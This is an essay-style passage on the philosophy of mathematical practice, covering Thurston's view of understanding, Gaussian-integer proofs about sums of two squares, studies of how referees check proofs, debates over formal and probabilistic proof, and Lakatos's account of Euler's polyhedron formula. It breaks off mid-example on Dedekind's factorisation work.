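# Mathematics as a Social Activity: How Understanding Is Gained, Shared and Judged

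## What mathematicians share besides theorems

The best-known products of mathematics are theorems, or proved statements, but mathematicians also invent definitions, collect examples, draw pictures, pass on methods, form hunches about what is true, and argue over which questions deserve effort. For most of the twentieth century, philosophers of mathematics paid little attention to these other activities. Since about 2000, a growing number have studied them under the name "philosophy of mathematical practice", drawing on mathematicians' writing about their own work and on history, sociology and psychology.

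### Proofs, concepts and hunches

A proof, in the ordinary sense, is an argument that a mathematician writes for human readers to show that a statement follows from accepted ones. The writer skips steps and trusts the reader to supply them, whereas a formal proof includes every step. In *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice*, Hamami and Morris define a formal proof within a system that has three parts: an artificial language whose formulas express mathematical statements, rules for deriving a formula from others, and formulas that serve as axioms. A formal proof is then a sequence of formulas in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule.

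Even a tiny theorem's proof can become much longer when it is written formally. In a collection of things that can be multiplied, call an element neutral if multiplying by it, on either side, changes nothing, as with the number 1. There cannot be two different neutral elements. If e and f are both neutral, then e·f = e because f is neutral, and e·f = f because e is neutral, so e = f. For a human reader, that is the whole proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* cites an estimate by the mathematician Yehuda Rav that the formal version, starting from the axioms of logic and of group theory, runs to about 30 lines. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, and programs called proof assistants do this. Most mathematicians seem to believe that, with enough patience, someone could expand any correct proof into a formal one.

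A definition fixes exactly what a term covers. A concept is looser, and a person can understand it well without knowing the definition, or know the definition without understanding the concept well. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, points out that a student can master the idea of "how many" without ever meeting the set-theoretic definition of a cardinal number. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993), lists ways mathematicians think about the derivative, including the slope of a tangent line, an instantaneous speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, what appears under a microscope of higher and higher power, and the textbook definition with epsilons and deltas. He remarks that the differences start to evaporate once someone writes all of these out precisely. But a student who knows only the textbook definition will not get far with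 a problem about speed.

In mathematics, intuition is a trained sense of what is true or worth trying, available before there is a proof. Thurston describes it as sensing something without knowing where it comes from, and says he has to quiet words and detailed pictures to attend to it. Tacit knowledge is what people show in doing something but cannot fully put into words. An experienced reader uses it to see at once which idea a page of equations is meant to express.

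Some unwritten knowledge is not tacit in this strict sense, because it can be put into words. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston discovered that specialists relied on results with no written source, and that some published theorems were "generally known to be false". Anyone who asked could get an explanation in conversation, but a person with access only to the library would have missed it.

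### One theorem, proved twice

An example from number theory shows what a mathematician might want from a proof once the theorem is no longer in doubt. The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Diophantus noted this in antiquity, in the *Arithmetica*. Avigad gives two proofs of the general theorem that if two whole numbers x and y are each a sum of two squares of whole numbers, then so is xy.

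The first proof uses school algebra. Let x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Multiplying out,

xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c².

Now subtract 2abcd and add it back again, which changes nothing, and group the terms:

xy = (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

That is a sum of two squares, so the proof is complete. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, the formula gives 4² + 7² = 65.

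Anyone who follows these lines will accept the theorem, but Avigad finds that they leave it mysterious, and it is easy to see why. The term 2abcd is introduced without explanation and happens to make the algebra work. The other form of 65 does not appear. Replacing d with −2, which is legitimate because (−2)² = 2², gives 8² + (−1)², but nothing in the calculation would lead anyone to try it.

The second proof uses i, a number whose square is −1. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Since −i also squares to −1, replacing i by −i throughout a correct calculation gives another correct calculation. This swap turns a number α into its conjugate, written α′, so the conjugate of a + bi is a − bi. Applying the swap to a correct multiplication shows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, (αβ)′ = α′β′.

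Next define the norm of α as N(α) = αα′. For α = a + bi this is

(a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − i²b² = a² + b².

So the norms of Gaussian integers are precisely the sums of two squares. And the norm of a product is the product of the norms, because

N(αβ) = αβ · α′β′ = αα′ · ββ′ = N(α)N(β).

The proof now takes one line. If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

A sceptic could object that this is just the first proof in different notation, and the objection has some merit. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, whose two parts are the two brackets from the school algebra. In the lecture notes *The Gaussian Integers*, Conrad proves the rule for norms by the same brute-force expansion. The second proof makes the theorem no more certain, and the reader has to learn a new kind of number to follow it.

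The gain lies in what a reader can do afterwards. The mysterious formula is now just the rule for multiplying two Gaussian integers. The two forms of 65 also have an explanation. In the Gaussian integers 5 and 13 both break up further:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Multiplying a Gaussian prime factor of 5 by one of 13 gives a Gaussian integer of norm 65. There are essentially two ways to choose the factors. The product (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i gives 65 = 4² + 7², and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i gives 65 = 8² + 1². The same method works for larger numbers. Conrad includes 17 = 4² + 1² and writes 1105 = 5 · 13 · 17 as 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 4² + 33². The one remaining choice of factors gives 23² + 24².

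Conrad also shows that a prime number can be a sum of two squares in at most one way, using the fact that Gaussian integers, like ordinary ones, factor into primes in essentially one way. Fermat had guessed that 2³² + 1, or 4,294,967,297, is prime. It equals 65,536² + 1², but Euler found that it also equals 62,264² + 20,449², which proves that it is not prime without the need to find a factor. A reader who knew only the school algebra would have no reason to connect sums of two squares with primality.

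### Thurston's question

Mathematicians often find new proofs of theorems that have already been proved, and their colleagues honour them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) gives the example of Atle Selberg, who received the Fields Medal partly for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how primes thin out among larger numbers that others had proved in the 1890s. If mathematicians wanted only to know which statements are true, a second proof of a secure theorem would be wasted effort.

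Thurston's essay is the best-known attempt to say what mathematicians want. It was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had proposed that mathematics should recognise speculation and rigorous proof as separate roles. Thurston thought that a single scale from speculation to rigour left out most of the subject. He chose to ask "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?", because asking how they prove theorems would assume that there is one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of theorems.

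Thurston argues that what mathematicians accomplish is finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, and that they succeed if people can then think more clearly and effectively. This view contrasts with what Thurston calls the definition-theorem-proof model, in which mathematicians start from given structures and axioms, state questions about them, and look for a chain of deductions that settles each one. That model doesn't explain where the questions come from. Adding speculation, as Jaffe and Quinn did, helps explain this but still treats theorems as the unit of output. Thurston came to this view partly after seeing colleagues leave the theory of foliations, a field in which Thurston had been proving many theorems.

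Much of Thurston's argument rests on two examples. The first is that people new to computers print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want the list. The second is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer calculation far too long for anyone to follow, and the proof caused controversy. Thurston thinks few people really doubted the result and that the unease came from a wish to understand it. This is plausible but not the only reading. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko used the same episode to ask whether something no person can survey counts as a proof at all, which is a worry about justification. Probably some mathematicians were worried about understanding and others about justification.

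The thesis is also easy to overstate. Thurston explicitly does not propose a lower standard of proof, and he grants that people sometimes want a result simply to cite it and build on it. The American Mathematical Society's *On the purpose of doing mathematics* (2011) reproduces a later, blunter version: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The words "by themselves" matter, since the Gaussian integers would be of little use to someone who could not rely on the rule for norms. Thurston's view is also the testimony of one very eminent mathematician, which Hanna and Larvor warn in *As Thurston Says?* is weak evidence for how mathematicians in general work.

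### A philosophy of what mathematicians do

Around 1900, philosophers of mathematics were mostly concerned with giving it secure foundations. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic, David Hilbert hoped to justify mathematics through the study of formal systems, and L. E. J. Brouwer wanted to rebuild it without some standard principles of logic. All three programmes ran into serious trouble. Frege's faced Russell's paradox, Hilbert's faced Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and Brouwer's would have had to give up a large amount of ordinary mathematics. From mid-century the debate shifted to whether numbers and sets exist, and how anyone could know about them. The main complaint against philosophers became that they could pursue these questions with little mathematics beyond arithmetic and set theory.

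An early dissenter was Imre Lakatos, whose *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) follows a theorem about solid figures through a long series of counterexamples and repairs, and presents mathematics as growing through criticism. Critics noted that Lakatos had worked from just two cases, one in topology and one in analysis. In 1988 William Aspray and Philip Kitcher named the dissenters the "maverick" tradition. The broader movement took shape in the 2000s. Its typical questions are why mathematicians prove the same theorem several times, what makes a proof explain something, and what diagrams and notations contribute.

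Its members disagree about how far to break with the older philosophy. The anti-foundational wing thinks the search for foundations was a mistake that has kept philosophers away from real mathematics. David Corfield writes of a "foundationalist filter" that needs dismantling, and Carlo Cellucci objects to treating justification, rather than discovery, as the main problem. The ecumenical wing, whose most prominent voice is Paolo Mancosu, thinks foundational work is worthwhile but covers only part of what philosophers should explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people in the field now hold something like the ecumenical view.

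The two proofs about sums of squares are consistent with that view. A logician could turn both into valid formal proofs, but would still have to explain why number theorists prefer the second. Lakatos's argument is harder to reconcile with that view. If proofs and counterexamples routinely change what a theorem's terms mean, then a picture of mathematics as deduction from fixed definitions is wrong about how the subject grows, and adding to it won't correct the error.

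*The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (Kitcher, 1984) gives the most quoted list of what makes up a mathematical practice: a language, accepted statements, accepted ways of reasoning, questions considered worth asking, and views about mathematics itself, including its goals and standards of proof. Moving from the first proof about squares to the second changes nearly all of these. The language gains the symbol i. The accepted statements now include the rule for norms and unique factorisation. Solving a problem about whole numbers by passing to a larger number system becomes a normal way to reason. New questions arise, such as how many ways a given number splits into two squares. Whether these changes count as improvements depends on the standards.

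Kitcher's list leaves out people. José Ferreirós, who builds on Kitcher, puts more weight on the agents who do the mathematics, and Jean Paul Van Bendegem and Bart Van Kerkhove put the community of mathematicians at the centre of their own version. The omission matters here because intuition and tacit knowledge exist only in people, and all five of Kitcher's components could survive on paper when nobody is left who can use them.

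If Thurston is even roughly right, finding a proof is one job among several. Other people have to check it, and may need better definitions before they can see what it is about. They have to build intuition for the new ideas, find out whether they and their students understand them, and pass them on before the few people who know the subject move to another. Someone also has to judge which proofs explain anything and which results were worth proving. Mathematicians developed their habits for all of this when every proof had a human author who understood it, which is no longer always the case.

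## Checking whether a proof is correct

A mathematician who has finished a proof usually posts it online and submits it to a journal, whose editor asks another specialist, the referee, to review it. A referee in an experimental science has to take the experiments on trust, but a mathematical paper should contain almost everything a trained reader needs to check it. A referee could therefore repeat the whole argument by working through every step. Few do, but most journal editors seem to think serious mistakes in published papers are rare.

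### What referees do

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, and on about 100 referees' reports. Most of the journals rank highly, so the findings may be more favourable than they would be for an average journal. Interviewees said refereeing a paper typically takes eight to ten hours, though one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Because refereeing takes so long, editors usually ask for only one report.

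Many interviewees said they would not read a paper line by line. A referee looks for the main structure of the argument and then for the steps that seem hard. People who have tried the problem themselves know where the difficulties are. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because "this is where the action has to be". Referees pay little attention to steps they could easily fill in themselves. They look closely at results that seem too strong for the methods used and at passages where the writing suddenly turns vague.

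Referees also consider who wrote the paper. Specialists with a good record get a lighter check, at least inside their own area, and new PhDs get a stricter one. One interviewee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second. Editors defend such shortcuts because referees have little time and the author is mainly responsible for correctness. But the steps that look fine to a referee probably looked fine to the author too, and those are the steps where any remaining mistakes must be.

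Referees rarely find an error that invalidates a result. Much more often they report a gap, meaning a step they cannot follow. A gap need not be a mistake, because every readable proof leaves steps out. The author can usually fill it. The referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem spent a summer on it, and one of them, Nick Katz, kept emailing questions that Wiles answered easily. Then Katz asked one that Wiles could not answer, which exposed a fundamental flaw that took Wiles about a year to repair. Katz had earlier sat through Wiles's lectures on the proof without noticing the flaw.

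Some disputes stay unresolved. One interviewee spent weeks checking a paper with a colleague, but they neither believed the result nor found a mistake. Another could not get anyone to give an opinion on a submission, and learned at a party that the specialists doubted it but had not found an error either.

### Watching mathematicians read

In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber observed eight mathematicians as they judged purported proofs, then questioned them about it. They mixed strict deduction with looser reasoning and tested doubtful steps on examples. How they checked an argument also depended on the branch of mathematics and on whether a student or a mathematician had written it.

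In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock compared the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 beginning undergraduates. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time looking at surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. Eye movements can't show what a reader is thinking, but this interpretation fits what referees say about gaps in proofs.

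The mathematicians in that experiment sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid. Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), asking 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one short argument from undergraduate calculus. Roughly a quarter accepted it and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted the argument stood by it after seeing a reason others had given for rejecting it, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the split.

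Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. That may be too strong a conclusion to draw from one borderline argument. The participants may also have imagined different readers, and a proof that is good enough for colleagues can leave out too much for a student. Still, the experiment undermines the common belief that experts always agree about elementary proofs.

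### The standard view

Mathematicians can disagree about a gap in a proof, so there ought to be a standard that settles who is right. On what philosophers call the standard view, a proof written for human readers is correct if it justifies the conclusion that a formal proof of the same theorem exists. The author does not have to produce the formal proof, and the referee may never think about one. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes this view as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians, probably through the influence of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name. Bourbaki held that an author can stop adding detail once experience suggests that translating the rest into a formal language would take only patience.

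The view explains how a dispute should end. A doubter asks why a step follows, the author supplies intermediate steps, and the doubter can ask again about each of those. If the proof is correct, the questions end at inferences that nobody contests. The view also fits experience with proof assistants. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, notes that people who write out published proofs for these programs sometimes have to repair minor slips, but do not conclude that a correct proof cannot be formalised.

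One objection is that most mathematicians cannot state the axioms of a formal system. Avigad replies that people enter a building on the ground floor and go down to the foundations only when something is wrong. Rav, who made the 30-line estimate, has a deeper objection. The writer of an ordinary proof usually states only that one thing follows from another. The reader has to work out why from what the terms mean, and Rav thinks no formal proof captures this.

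A third problem, which Avigad thinks lies behind much of the scepticism, is that even an easy result in number theory can need thousands of formal steps, and one wrong step ruins a formal proof. If a checker has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, independently of the others, the chance of judging every step correctly is about 37% for 100 steps, under 14% for 200 and under 2% for 400. An ordinary proof leaves out most of the steps, so it should be an even worse guide to whether a flawless formal proof exists. It also relies on earlier papers, which have the same problem. By this reasoning, mathematicians should hardly ever be right about a long proof, but they plainly do better than that.

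Jody Azzouni treats the existence of a formal proof as the public test of correctness, but thinks a mathematician can know a theorem without being able to write such a proof. Readers rely instead on what Azzouni calls inference packages, bundled ways of reasoning about a topic that cover many formal steps at once. Avigad thinks this is partly right, but it doesn't explain why anyone should trust the packages.

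Avigad's own answer starts from the fact that an ordinary proof can contain errors, such as a misstated lemma (an intermediate result), and still establish its theorem if the repair is easy. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can speak reliably about the characters' motives but not about how often the letter p occurs, and Avigad suggests that judging a proof is more like judging the motives. Mathematicians also make proofs easier to judge by reducing what the reader has to check, making errors easy to spot, and keeping several routes to the same conclusion.

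Analogy can reduce the amount of checking. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, and the proof depends on division with a remainder smaller than the divisor, as in 17 = 3·5 + 2. A reader who knows that proof and wants the same result for the Gaussian integers can concentrate on whether such a division still exists. It does, and α can be divided by β by rounding the real and imaginary parts of the exact quotient to the nearest whole numbers. Each part moves by at most ½, so the rounding error has norm at most ¼ + ¼ = ½. The remainder is β times that error, so its norm is at most half the norm of β. Most of the old proof then carries over.

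Known counterexamples can help readers find errors without checking a proof line by line. Suppose an argument about groups, which are systems of things that can be multiplied and divided, uses the rule (ab)² = a²b². The left side means abab and the right side aabb, and the two agree only if ab = ba. A trained reader will immediately think of a group where this fails, such as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Let a and b be two different flips of the triangle. Each flip undoes itself, so a²b² leaves the triangle where it was. But one flip followed by the other is a third of a turn, so (ab)² is two thirds of a turn.

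A step is less likely to fail if it can be justified in several ways. If three independent arguments each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. But the arguments may not be independent. Arguments that rest on the same faulty paper fail together, and arguments that appeal to the same misleading picture may too. Avigad shows how mathematicians could be reliable while using formal proof as their standard, but how reliable they are is an empirical question.

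### Belief as a social process

Some forty years earlier, three computer scientists, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, had answered the question of reliability without relying on formal proof. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a piece of software meets its specification, would fail because it copies a false picture of mathematics.

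De Millo and colleagues begin with proofs that turned out to be wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Since proofs can fail and almost none are formal, confidence in a theorem must come from what people do with its proof. De Millo and colleagues call a proof a message. Its author tries it out on colleagues, and drops it if nobody finds it interesting or believable. A written draft then circulates, and referees read it. After publication, other mathematicians put the theorem in their own words, generalise it, use it in further proofs and connect it with other fields. When Paul Cohen introduced forcing, a technique in set theory, in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood it. It became convincing as others restated it in algebraic terms and found uses for it.

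On this account, program verifications do not go through this process. They are long and dull, and nobody is eager to tell a friend about one. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could only take them on faith.

In their most telling case, two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, and each had every reason to look for a mistake in the other's, but neither found one. A third group then produced another proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese team went back to reconsider. So experts can fail to find an error that must be there, even when they are motivated to find it. Opinion shifted because there was now a second proof of the American result, as one would expect from Avigad's account.

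Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, had attacked an earlier version of the paper, from 1977, in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He agreed that communication is essential to mathematics and that long formal proofs convince nobody. But he replied that people who proved programs correct did discuss their proofs with one another, and that De Millo and colleagues had made such proofs look unfit for discussion by describing only ugly ones. He thought a good formal treatment was the most concise way to capture an understanding and pass it on. Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, made a related complaint in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, saying that De Millo and colleagues had offered a choice between no verification and a version that only its most naive supporters wanted.

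Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, recounts that in 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer largely set the social argument aside and called verification a "category error". He argued that a proof is about something abstract, such as an algorithm, whereas a running program is a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Paulson answers that programmers always work with a model of their machine and assume that the hardware and other software behave correctly. Someone has to make sure those assumptions hold, but not necessarily by proving them. Fetzer also held that a proof is valid or invalid whatever people believe about it. Kempe's flawed proof, which was accepted for eleven years, supports this.

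The 1979 argument's account of mathematics has held up better than its forecast about program verification. De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real program, but proof assistants have since accepted formal proofs of very long theorems. They also assumed that formal proofs are worthless without human readers, and mechanical checkers put that assumption in doubt. Their account of how theorems gain credit conflicts with the standard view less than it may seem to. They allow that mathematicians who finally accept a theorem believe that formal logic could demonstrate it, even if nobody ever does so. The social process can therefore explain why people believe a theorem, while the standard view can describe what they believe about its proof.

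### What a reader should not have to take on trust

The social process works only if mathematicians can check one another's results. Easwaran (2008) turns this into a condition on proofs in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calling a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of the theorem just by considering the proof, without relying on the author's word.

The condition should exclude arguments like the Miller–Rabin test, a fast way to check whether a large number n is prime. The test picks numbers at random and checks whether any of them is a "witness", which proves that n is composite (not prime). If k picks produce no witness, the test declares n prime. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, gives the chance that a composite number passes the test as less than 1 in 4ᵏ. For 20 picks that is less than one in a trillion,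 far smaller than the chance of an error in a long published proof. Yet mathematicians do not accept the result as a proof that n is prime.

Don Fallis had argued that this is inconsistent, because mathematicians do accept proofs that are incomplete, very long or partly done by computer. Easwaran's defence is that those proofs are transferable and the probabilistic one is not. A reader who receives a list of 20 numbers, none of them a witness, has good evidence only if the author picked the numbers at random, and has to take that on trust. An author who tried thousands of numbers and reported only 20 that were not witnesses could send the same list.

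Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, rejects the defence and argues that randomised arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition. A reader can pick 20 new numbers and run the test again, though Easwaran's supporters could say that this reader has gathered new evidence rather than been convinced by what the author wrote. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, grants that the community's goals matter and that transferability serves some of them, but denies that it explains why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. This seems right, because transferability gives a reason to prefer deductive proofs but not to ban probabilistic ones.

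Silvia De Toffoli proposes that proofs should be shareable, meaning that suitably trained people can grasp and check them for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this norm beside Easwaran's. Shareability rules out a private insight that its owner cannot put into a form others can follow, however reliable that person's insights have been. Taken strictly, it also rules out a formal proof so long that only a machine can get through it. Easwaran's norm is more lenient towards computers, and Easwaran accepts proofs that rely partly on computer calculations. Both norms concern what a trained reader could do, so an unread proof can meet them.

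### Trusting what others have checked

Mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) treats this as knowledge by testimony, which means knowing something because someone else says so. One example is Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem in geometry, which is 1,728 pages long in preprint. The mathematician Thomas Hales, wondering whether to cite it, thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year. Some philosophers think people may accept testimony unless they have a reason to doubt it, while others think people need positive grounds first. A mathematician who relies on a published theorem has some grounds, such as the author's record and the journal's standing, and the value of those grounds depends on the refereeing.

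Geist and colleagues wrote to 27 journal editors in 2009 and received 13 replies. Of the 11 who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted this for only some proofs. On average, the editors thought 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of middle-ranking ones. These are impressions from very few people, but editors do commission the referees' reports.

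The same paper measures agreement between referees using kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78. Seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems, ranged from 0.20 to 0.56, and two journals in neuroscience and two conferences in information science averaged 0.13. So referees agree more where results rest on proof. But these scores measure agreement on whether to accept a paper, which also depends on interest and novelty. Computer science referees may also submit a report without having checked the details, so two referees can agree without either having checked the proofs.

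Nobody seems to know how many published proofs are wrong. The often-repeated claim that half of all printed papers contain flaws comes from a remark an editor made partly in jest. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but without a count of the papers examined, his list can't be used to calculate an error rate. There is better evidence about how errors are found. According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, this usually happens when someone tries to use a result or prove it another way, and the person who finds the mistake is most often the author. One of them withdrew an accepted paper after noticing, while reading the printer's proofs, a serious error that the referee had missed. Someone else proved the same theorem two years later. Theorems are therefore probably more reliable than their published proofs, and widely used theorems are probably very reliable.

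The rest of the literature is much less protected against mistakes. A paper that nobody uses may have had one reader besides its author, and that reader may have skipped whatever looked plausible. In some specialities perhaps five people in the world can follow the details, and editors complain that there are too many papers for the available referees. Mistakes can also spread when papers rely on earlier results. One interviewee recalled watching a doctoral student present a nearly finished thesis at the blackboard and seeing that the result could not be true. The student had checked every computation, but the thesis relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

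## Finding the right definitions

A referee usually takes a paper's definitions as given and checks whether the argument works. It is often harder to judge whether the author defined the right things. Number theorists say that Bernhard Riemann made it possible to prove the prime number theorem. Riemann took the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, let s be a complex number, and studied the resulting function, now called the zeta function. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin then proved the theorem in 1896. Avigad asks what "possible" can mean here, and concludes that writing down a definition can be a substantial achievement because it makes new ways of reasoning possible.

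### Euler's formula

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), Lakatos retells the later history of this formula as a discussion in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes.

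The teacher begins with a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. V and E stay the same and F drops by one, so the formula holds if the flat network has V − E + F = 1. For the cube this is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Next, draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one region, so the total does not change. The cube's five squares become ten triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 is still 1. Finally, remove triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one region, or two edges, one corner and one region, so the total stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

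Within two years Simon Lhuilier had published examples of solids that break the formula. One is a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals enclosed others. This solid has twice as many corners, edges and faces as a cube, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another is a square picture frame made of four bars that meet in diagonal joints. Each bar has 4 long faces and 4 long edges, and each joint adds 4 corners and 4 edges. That makes 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

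### What to do with a counterexample

A pupil in Lakatos's classroom replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Earlier writers had defined a polyhedron as a solid with flat faces. The pupil defines it as a surface made of polygons, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, each with a total of 2. But two tetrahedra joined along an edge also form a surface made of polygons, and they give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. August Möbius excluded them in 1865 by requiring that exactly two polygons meet at every edge. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières, who thought that Cauchy's proof should have ended all doubt, excluded the picture frame with a condition about how planes cut through a solid. Each new definition narrows the word "polyhedron" to protect the theorem. Richard Baltzer went furthest in 1860, proposing in effect that only solids that obey the formula are genuine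 polyhedra, which makes the formula true by definition.

Even the word "face" is open to dispute. Johannes Kepler's "urchin" is a spiky solid made of 12 five-pointed stars that pass through one another. If the stars count as its faces, it gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If only the triangles visible on the outside count, it has 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 corners, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

Another pupil would keep the word's meaning and limit the theorem to polyhedra that seem safe, such as the convex ones, which have no dents or holes. This approach, called exception-barring, gives a true theorem that leaves out too much. An L-shaped block is not convex, but it has 12 − 18 + 8 = 2, and Cauchy's proof works for it. Limiting the theorem to convex solids also doesn't explain why the formula fails for the frame.

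The teacher goes back to the proof to find the step that fails. The picture frame can't be stretched flat even with a face removed, because of the tunnel through its middle. So the teacher turns that step into a condition and calls a polyhedron "simple" if its surface can be stretched flat once a face has been removed. The pupils then find a simple polyhedron that breaks the improved theorem. A small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's top gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. What remains of the larger cube's top is a square ring, and a diagonal from its inner edge to its outer edge does not cut it in two, so the diagonal adds an edge without adding a region. The teacher therefore also requires every face to be simply connected, meaning that any diagonal cuts it in two. Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation, because an assumption hidden in the proof becomes part of the theorem.

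After this the frame is still a polyhedron, and mathematicians have two new concepts that they would have had little reason to define before they examined the proof. Lakatos calls such concepts proof-generated. They also help to explain the exceptions. In the later parts of Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, the pupils arrive at a general formula. For a connected surface, V − E + F is 2, minus 2 for each tunnel, plus 1 for each ring-shaped face with a single hole. For a solid with several separate surfaces, the totals are added together. This gives 0 for the frame, 3 for the stacked cubes and 4 for the hollow cube. A cube with a square hole drilled through it obeys Euler's formula by luck, because its one tunnel subtracts 2 and its two ring-shaped faces add 2.

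The real history was less orderly, since Lhuilier found nearly the same general formula in 1812–13 by guessing from the exceptions, and could not prove the part about tunnels. Lakatos's other main example fits the pattern better. In 1821 Cauchy argued that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite value at every point, their sum is continuous. But sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … adds up to x/2 between −π and π and then jumps. Niels Abel pointed out this exception in 1826 and restricted himself to a safe class of functions. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to the proof and found the hidden assumption. Closer to the jump, the series needs more and more terms to reach a given accuracy, but the proof needs a single number of terms that is enough for every x. That condition, uniform convergence, is now a standard part of analysis.

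### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

The logician Solomon Feferman admired Lakatos's case studies but thought he relied too much on one pattern of discovery. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, points out that Lakatos himself dates the method only from the 1840s, so it can't explain how mathematics grew before then. Imaginary numbers, group theory and linear algebra did not enter mathematics in response to counterexamples. Mathematicians developed the last two because these theories organised a great deal of material around a few abstract ideas. Feferman also thinks that ordinary logic can describe what happened to Euler's formula. People first claimed that every A is a B, then found that they needed a further condition C. That is a fair description of the finished theorem, but it doesn't explain how people found C, which was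 the hard part.

Later writers sympathetic to Lakatos mostly concede that the pattern is not universal. De Benedetto (2023) places concepts on a range from "Lakatosian" to "Euclidean", depending on how they change, and compares polyhedra with early concepts of a group and with the quaternions, William Rowan Hamilton's four-part numbers. This keeps the method as an account of some concepts but gives up the claim that mathematics in general grows this way. Corfield, in *Argumentation and the mathematical process*, praises Lakatos for studying how concepts stretch, but says the method covers only changes to a concept's definition and misses deeper kinds of development. Mormann (2002), in *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics*, argues that concepts change mainly through variation of axioms, which seems to fit group theory better.

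### Better concepts for theorems already proved

Richard Dedekind's work on factorisation shows how a concept can improve when nobody has refuted anything. Unlike the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + b√−5 do not have unique factorisation. For example,

6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

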